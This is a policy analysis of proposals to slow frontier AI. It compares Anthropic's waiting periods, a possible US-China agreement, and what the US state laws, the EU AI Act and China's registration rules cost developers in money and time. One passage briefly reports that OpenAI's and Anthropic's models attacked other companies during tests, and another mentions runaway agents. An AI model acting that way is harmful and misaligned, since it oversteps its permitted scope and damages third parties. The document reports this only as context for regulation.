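ChinaTalk concludes that the United States doesn't necessarily need an agreement to regulate, but josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues from game theory that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. ChinaTalk's case is more persuasive for release delays than for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. As the article points out, a company that holds back a finished model can continue to build more capable ones. The delay gives it time to test that model, but doesn't give alignment research much time to catch up with the next one. Release delays therefore sacrifice the least lead, but they also provide the least of the extra time for alignment research that Amodei wants.

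### Companies that slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It dropped its unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and made pausing depend on having a significant lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rational team does the same, since a leader with almost no lead can take almost no precautions without losing it. But if the nearest rival is another American company only a few months behind, the condition will rarely hold. The change is therefore some evidence for a mandate, because a company can't rely on itself to keep such a promise when its rivals are close.

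OpenAI and Anthropic still interrupted some of their work in 2026. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that the company was improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, that no incident caused the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

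Other work continued or grew. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes could help protect the American lead from theft.

Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The national lead needn't shrink by that much, because the delay applied only to Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If Google's next model is as good as Anthropic's would have been, Anthropic will lose customers, but the United States will lose little of its lead. It is too early to tell whether Chinese developers have gained, because the postponed training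 has not yet begun.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal "speed limit" on self-improvement. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Diario TI reports that he would also let regulators block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not say what the thresholds should be.

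The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the industry to a car that ought to stop, rather than slow down, in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off to reach the dangerous level. Over six generations, waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months.

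The longer waits would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but they could also use up the whole American lead if Chinese developers didn't wait. These totals are upper limits, because a company's staff could still use its older models to work on the next one during each wait. The actual delay depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. If the speedup is small, waiting uses up little of the lead but also gains little time.

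### An agreement with China

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks it should resume development only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

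Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The two men mainly disagree about how much time alignment research needs. A wider lead might provide enough time if the research needs a year or two. If it needs a decade, no plausible lead would be enough, and a mandate without an agreement could provide only part of that time.

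So far, the two governments have agreed only to talk. In September, when Xi Jinping visited the United States, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the promise of more cooperation. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

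Amodei hopes for further restrictions in four stages. The first and easiest would be a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons. The second would be a duty to test powerful models before release, and the third a shared limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The last would be a full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify the speed limit either. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that led to limits on missiles. Satellites can count missile launchers, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.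 Inspectors inside the data centers could tell the difference, but each government would have to let them into some of its most valuable facilities.

Even American regulators might struggle to enforce such a limit at home. On *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. China also has reason to doubt that the United States could keep its side of a deal. No American law limits how fast companies develop AI, and Trump has refused to slow them down. An American promise to slow down would depend on either a mandate or the companies' continued goodwill, so anyone who wants China to slow down has a reason to support an American mandate.

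China may also refuse any deal that preserves the lead Amodei wants. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept permanent second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If chip controls count as throttling, then by Salib's argument they are more useful as something to trade for a Chinese slowdown than as a lasting barrier. Amodei wants to keep the controls during negotiations, which gives China less to gain from an agreement.

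The first Chinese response to Amodei's essay was hostile. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. One editorial doesn't settle what Xi would accept, but it suggests that chip controls may increase enmity, which Amodei's plan doesn't account for. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that increase could outweigh the benefit of a longer lead. If controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.44.

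In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei's plan depends on that danger being serious, because otherwise the United States could accept a smaller lead and slow down further.

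Limiting China's access to chips may not be the best way to slow it down. The New Indian Express describes a newer model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears China would do. The model suggests that the follower stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, rather than when it has fewer chips. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, he has the emphasis backwards, and a hotline for telling Chinese officials about American accidents could slow Chinese developers more than its modest terms suggest.

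## What American and European mandates cost in money and time

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one. Existing safety mandates require much less. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and the European Union imposes its own duties on them. These laws mainly require developers to write and publish documents and report problems. None requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a model.

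| Law | When it applies | Who has the heaviest duties | Can it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | No, but a report must accompany the release |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same | Only if the developer hasn't filed a statement and paid a fee |
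| Illinois's SB 315 | Filing from January 2027, safety framework and audits from January 2028 | The same | Only if the developer hasn't filed a statement and paid a fee |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models that could pose "systemic" risks | No approval needed, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

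### Three states with nearly the same law

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main requirement is a public "frontier AI framework" in which a large developer explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside testers and the risks of models used only internally.

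When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can go in the system card, a document developers already tend to publish at release. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

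Under SB 53, the report on a new model is due when the model comes out, and no official has to read it first. The law could still delay a release in one way, because a large developer has to follow its own framework. If a company has promised not to release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, it must wait for the safeguards or change the promise. It can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company afraid of losing to a Chinese rival could loosen its framework and release the model.

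SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow, since a developer has to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. If Chinese spies copied a frontier model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not by itself require the developer to tell California. This keeps the number of reports low but weakens the case that the law protects the American lead by improving security.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's, including both thresholds, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement every two years with a new office in the state's financial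 regulator, and pay a share of that office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it doesn't require showing that a model is safe.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. However, legislators removed an audit requirement that was in the original bill.

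Illinois adopted an annual audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and examines its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the models for dangerous abilities, which would cost much more.

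The Illinois audit happens once a year rather than once per model, so a release doesn't have to wait for it. A bad result doesn't block a release either. The auditor describes what the company did wrong, and the company publishes a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying. This reduces the risk that an audit leaks secrets to a Chinese or American competitor.

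Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises clients that the three laws are similar enough for a developer to run one compliance program instead of three. That program would follow the shortest deadline for reporting incidents and add the Illinois audit. The paper also describes the laws as a national framework in practice, which weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, at least for this kind of law.

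### The European duties

The EU's rules cover many more companies. Since August 2, 2025, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to prepare technical documents, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models could pose systemic risks must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against theft and test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. According to Crowell & Moring, the EU's computing threshold is 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American one.

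The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year after they began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% figure is higher for any company with revenue above €500 million, so a large developer risks far more in Europe than in California. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

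A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with advice from the industry and others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signing reduces a company's administrative burden. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign. Mondaq's *AI Act* quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as writing that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it objected more to the copyright and transparency chapters than to safety testing.

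In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The law requires no approval before release, but this power could still cause delays, because a developer unsure whether the Commission will accept its tests may test for longer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has encouraged such caution, telling reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She has also spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to take, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If that guidance became a fixed minimum, the EU would have a mandatory waiting period.

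Such a wait would apply only to the European market. A developer would lose European revenue for a while, and European companies would have to use older models, but the American lead in capability would hardly shrink.

### Why some products reached Europe late

In the best-known cases where companies launched AI products late in Europe or withheld them altogether, they mostly blamed laws other than the EU's AI Act. Opponents of regulation often cite such cases, but the best-known ones all date from before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

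In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information. Bard launched there about a month later. In June 2024, the same regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta put off the European launch of its assistant until March 2025. Both cases concerned privacy law. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhone users in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require the largest technology companies to open their products to rivals. Those users got the features the following spring.

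Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle both images and text, is a little less clear. The company complained generally of an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its specific problem was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* also describes data regulators as a separate obstacle for companies that want to launch AI products in the EU.

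These delays lasted from one month to about nine, so European regulation can delay products for European users. They provide little evidence about safety mandates, though, because a company that trains on people's private posts has a privacy problem even if its model is safe. The AI Act could have contributed to later delays, but companies don't always explain why a product is unavailable in a country.

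### How much of the work is new?

There are few estimates of what these laws cost. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a "high-risk" system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of its value, and that verifying compliance would cost up to €7,500 more. Those figures are for systems such as hiring software. They don't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

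Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge has argued that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of development. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) reasoned that rules based on computing power fall only on companies rich enough to buy that power. This reasoning is sensible, but he gave no figures. Meta's objections to the Code don't include a cost estimate either.

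The developers' behavior is better evidence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include a finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. For these companies, much of the required work is therefore not an added burden. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the strictest of the three state laws, two years after opposing SB 1047. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary framework designed to fit all three laws. A company is unlikely to welcome a law that it expects to slow it down noticeably, but it might accept a small burden to avoid a stricter law or because the burden would be heavier for smaller rivals.

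For a company like OpenAI, the new costs are mainly the Illinois audit, state fees, quarterly summaries, whistleblower channels and legal review. The company also can no longer quietly drop a practice it used to follow by choice. In Europe, the training-data summary and the documents for other businesses may also be new work, but they have more to do with copyright and transparency than with safety.

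Nobody has yet paid for an Illinois audit, and the law doesn't set a price. Alexander guesses that Apollo Research's whole yearly budget is $15 million. If an audit cost that much, it would add less than 0.1% to OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending.

A more generous guess is that all the American and European safety duties together require 100 extra full-time employees, at $500,000 each per year. That team would cost $50 million a year, or 0.26% of OpenAI's research and development spending. The same team would cost 10% of a developer's $500 million research budget, although a smaller company would probably need fewer people.

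Fines also give a rough idea of how much the states expect their mandates to matter. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about what OpenAI spent on research and development every half hour in 2025. Illinois fines companies $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. A company that cared only about money would not spend heavily to avoid such penalties, although bad publicity and repeated violations could cost it more. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is a much stronger threat.

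### Turning money into days

To compare a cost with a lead of several months, we have to convert it into time. Effective training compute is the processing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose that it grows by a factor g every year. If a mandate raises a developer's costs by a fraction c, a fixed budget buys only 1/(1 + c) as much training. The developer makes up the difference after d years of growth, where g^d = 1 + c. The delay in years is therefore

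d = ln(1 + c) / ln(g).

If g is 5, Alexander's 1% overhead would delay an American developer by ln(1.01)/ln(5), or 0.0062 years, which is a little over two days.

| Extra cost | Delay if compute grows 3-fold a year | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (100 employees at OpenAI) | 0.9 days | 0.6 days | 0.4 days |
| 1% | 3 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| 2% | 7 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 32 days | 22 days | 15 days |
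| 49% | 132 days | 90 days | 63 days |

Faster growth shortens these delays, because the developer makes up the lost compute sooner. At any of these growth rates, an overhead of 1% or 2% delays a developer by days, while recent estimates of the American lead are between three and nine months.

The delay also doesn't accumulate. A developer that pays 1% extra every year stays about two days behind where it would have been, because the first year's overhead doesn't make the second year's any larger.

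This would change if a mandate lowered the growth rate itself, for instance by slowing every experiment or scaring away investors. If g fell from 5 to 4.9, the developer would lose between four and five days every year, or about 23 days after five years. Krishnan's worry about friction is in effect a worry that g would fall. The formula can't establish whether he is right, but it shows that even a small lasting effect on growth would eventually outweigh the direct cost of compliance.

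Another weakness of the formula is that it measures only money, although a few senior researchers can matter more to a new model than their salaries suggest. If a mandate kept those researchers busy with reports for a month, the budget would understate the loss. The three state laws seem to require work mostly from lawyers, managers and safety staff, but real risk assessments need good researchers too.

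### If developers had to wait for approval

A mandate that required approval would have a very different effect from any existing law. If an agency took 90 days to examine each new model, and development halted during that time, the delay would be equivalent to a 49% increase in costs, assuming fivefold annual growth. For OpenAI, that would have meant more than $9 billion in 2025. The delay would also use up the whole American lead by the lowest recent estimate and a third of it by the highest.

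But whether a developer loses 90 days of progress depends on which work it has to stop during the wait. A developer that finishes a new model every four months can start training the next one right away if it only has to delay the release. Customers then get each model three months late, but the delay doesn't grow with each release, and the developer's best internal model is as good as it would have been without the wait.

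If the developer needed approval before it could begin training, and its chips stood idle while it waited, it would finish a model every seven months instead of every four. After three models it would be nine months behind schedule. That delay equals the highest estimate of the lead over Chinese developers, so a rule like this could hand the lead to China.

In practice, seeking approval for training need not delay a developer by the full 90 days. The developer could apply while its previous model was still training, or use its chips for experiments and serving customers while it waited. Belfield suggested that regulators might eventually approve both training runs and releases. He expected the risk assessment before training to add little burden, because companies already spend a long time planning such runs and check them internally. If a company could apply three months before it was ready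 to train, the approval might cause no delay. Applying early would work less well for a company that changes its plans at the last minute, as companies in a fast-moving field often do.

Belfield also assumed that a company would do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn. An approval law would have to define which of these count as new, and its agency would need enough experts to examine several at once. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office in the summer of 2026 to monitor companies from around the world, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. An approval agency that small could easily take longer than 90 days.

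A three-month delay in releasing a model also affects training indirectly. The company starts earning money from the model later and learns later how customers use it, but Chinese developers also have to wait longer before they can copy the model's outputs. The delay in revenue probably matters little to a developer with large cash reserves. It would matter much more to a company that depended on each new model to pay for the next.

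### Do the laws bind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot?

None of the four laws exempts a developer for being Chinese. According to Crowell & Moring, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, wherever the company is based. New York's law explicitly applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Offering a model as a free download can count as deployment, since all three states define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying.

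The EU takes a similar approach. According to Arab 48, an open license can excuse a developer from some paperwork unless its model poses systemic risks, but the duties on copyright and training data apply either way.

Whether a developer is covered depends more on the compute thresholds than on its nationality. Researchers estimate the compute used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters it uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, its main model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, but Crowell & Moring say that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 so far. They cite a projection of about 30 such models by 2027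 and more than 200 by 2030, so a Chinese developer that keeps growing should eventually pass the American threshold.

The states count the revenue of affiliated companies toward the $500 million threshold, so Alibaba's online shops put it far above the line. A younger company such as Moonshot might stay below it and have only the lighter duties, even if it trained a large enough model. DeepSeek's position could depend on whether its parent hedge fund's revenue counts.

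Opponents of mandates are partly right that the state laws bind American developers more tightly, because the thresholds exempt companies that train with less compute, and Chinese developers have less of it. Small American companies are exempt for the same reason. The thresholds also favor developers that use distillation, which gives them some of the benefit of Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing power. The states' definitions don't mention compute that another company spent on the original model, so a distilled model could be quite capable and still fall below the threshold. Even so, its developer avoids only the duties, which seem to take a company of OpenAI's size a few days at most.

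In Europe, the difference is more in how willingly companies cooperate. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still missing from the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all signed. The law still applies to the Chinese companies, and if they choose to comply, they may have more work to do because they can't use the Code's ready-made way of showing compliance.

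On August 29, 2026, the European Commission began sending companies legally binding requests for information, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One group of requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models attacked other companies during tests. Another group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Arab 48 says the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission hasn't named them.

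These requests are the closest that any of the four laws has publicly come to enforcement against a Chinese developer. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. In the United States, only California could have acted so far, because the other two laws haven't taken effect yet.

A European privacy case shows what might happen if a Chinese company refused to cooperate. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had claimed that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download and run the open-weight models. The Commission would have the same problem if it withdrew a Chinese open-weight model for safety reasons. It could end the developer's own service in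 Europe and keep careful companies from using the model, which would help American and European competitors, but it couldn't remove the copies that people already had.

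## What China's registration and content rules cost its developers

Unlike the American and European laws, China's rules require something close to official approval before a release, though only for services offered to the public in mainland China. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang called this a licensing requirement and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one. The argument against Western mandates assumes that regulation slows Western developers more than Chinese ones, which is wrong if registration slows DeepSeek and Alibaba as much as SB 53 slows OpenAI.

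### From a finished model to a public launch

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot it has trained to users in China has to comply with three sets of rules, which took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The oldest covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or posts a person sees. It introduced security assessments and required companies to register algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The next, from January 2023, covers synthetic media such as deepfakes and cloned voices. It requires app stores to check that an app has registered before they list it, according to *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, a ChinaTalk article by an anonymous contributor called L-squared.

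The most important rules for a chatbot are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A provider must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", take steps against discrimination, and train on data and models from lawful sources. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". L-squared cites a law firm's experience that even letting users post comments could be enough to trigger this requirement.

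The company tests its data and model, or hires somebody to do so, then submits the results through its local branch of the CAC. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, describes two routes. A company that runs a model it has built or fine-tuned needs a full registration with the national CAC. An app that only uses somebody else's registered model needs a shorter local registration, which normally skips the review of how the model was trained. After launch, the app has to display the model's name and registration number.

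The company must also repeat the in-house assessment after a major update. A draft from October 2023 would have made it register again too, according to L-squared. The final text omits that requirement, but the Interim Measures still require a company to amend its registration when the registered details change.

The Interim Measures have large exemptions. They don't apply to companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. An investor told L-squared that many Chinese companies used this exemption to build internal tools on foreign open models. A Chinese developer that sells only to foreigners is also exempt. The rules still cover developers that sell to Chinese businesses, because regulators count business customers as part of the public, but L-squared found that regulators tend to ask less of these services. The Measures don't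 mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as offering a service.

The regulator can warn a company that breaks the rules, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service. Other laws, such as those on data security, add further penalties.

### What the assessment tests

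The Interim Measures don't explain how to assess a chatbot. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and is translated into English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

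| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | At least 200 | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | At least 100 | At least 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | None required | At least 20 |
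| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | None required | At least 20 |
| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None required | At least 20 |

The company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it should update monthly. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers, and the second has at least 500 that the chatbot should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on topics such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail, so the developer has to teach it acceptable answers.

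| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

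The 90% requirement applies to what the model writes before any filtering, so a company can't pass by putting a keyword filter on top of an uncensored model. It also can't use a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy.

These tests should be cheap for a large developer. The company has to check at least 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers by hand, which one person could do in under five weeks at two minutes each. The standard also requires companies to filter all their training data, but software can do most of that. If DeepSeek had run a small classification model, with 100 million parameters, over all 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train V3, the filtering would have taken about 3 × 10^21 calculations, at two per parameter for each token. That is less than a thousandth of the computing used to train V3. Writing fresh questions every month, training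 the people who label data and fixing a model that fails probably cost more.

The rules have also become looser. The 2024 document barred companies from training on information that China blocks online, and from building services on another company's model unless that model was registered. Neither rule is in the 2025 standard, which also moves most of the numbers into an appendix "for reference" and keeps only the 90% requirement and the 5% limit on data sources in the main text. The 2024 document also required providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies can now set that threshold themselves. Earlier, the drafters had dropped a requirement to get users' consent before training on what they typed, and accepted an easy way to opt out instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security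 requirement for GAI service providers*.

Tech Jacks Solutions lists the 2025 standard as recommended rather than mandatory. Companies may still feel they have to follow it, because it supports registration, according to its introduction, and a company that ignored it would have to convince the CAC in some other way.

### Labels, incidents and artificial companions

Since September 1, 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI rules in 2025, notes that the EU and California have passed similar requirements, so labeling gives neither side much of an advantage.

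Most network operators in China must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC within four hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The kinds of incident also differ. TC260's guidance for generative AI counts serious violations of socialist core values as incidents, alongside large data leaks. Providers should report them immediately if there are five in 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users or if they might harm society.

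Newer rules on humanlike AI took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover systems that imitate human personality and ways of thinking in continuous emotional interactions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that providers may not offer virtual partners to minors. Providers must also respond to risks to users and give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Latham & Watkins explain that a provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

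These rules have already led companies to withdraw some products. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the rules approached. But these agents are consumer products, and removing them doesn't weaken Alibaba's next model.

Enforcement has concentrated on content and registration. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase targeted unregistered models, among other things. By that June, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents and 820,000 pieces of content under the local regulator's guidance, according to Mondaq. The regulator also summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, a chat app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

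### How long registration takes

The best-known wait was for Ernie Bot, a chatbot that the search company Baidu unveiled on March 16, 2023, but didn't open to the general public until August 31, five and a half months later. This delay is a poor guide to how long registration takes now, because Baidu spent most of it waiting for the rules themselves. The Interim Measures didn't exist when Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, and the chatbot opened to the public about two weeks after they took effect. Baidu may also have needed some of the time to improve it.

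According to a 2023 news article cited by L-squared, registration could take two to three months, and one employee dealt with regulators almost three times a week. An employee of a Beijing software company told L-squared that the regulators themselves weren't clear about what they wanted. The official limit for processing an algorithm registration was then 30 days, so much of the delay probably came from questions and corrections. These accounts come from a few companies in the system's first months, and nothing comparable is available for 2026.

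The CAC does publish how many services have registered.

| Date in 2026 | Full registrations | Local registrations of apps |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31 | 1,245 | 955 |

The June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the August ones from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) and the October ones from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC completed about 64 full registrations a month from June to October, so more than a few companies can complete registration. But the total doesn't show how long each registration takes. The CAC could complete 64 a month whether each one took three days or three months. In the second case, it would have about 190 applications under review at once. The notices also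 leave out how many companies failed or gave up.

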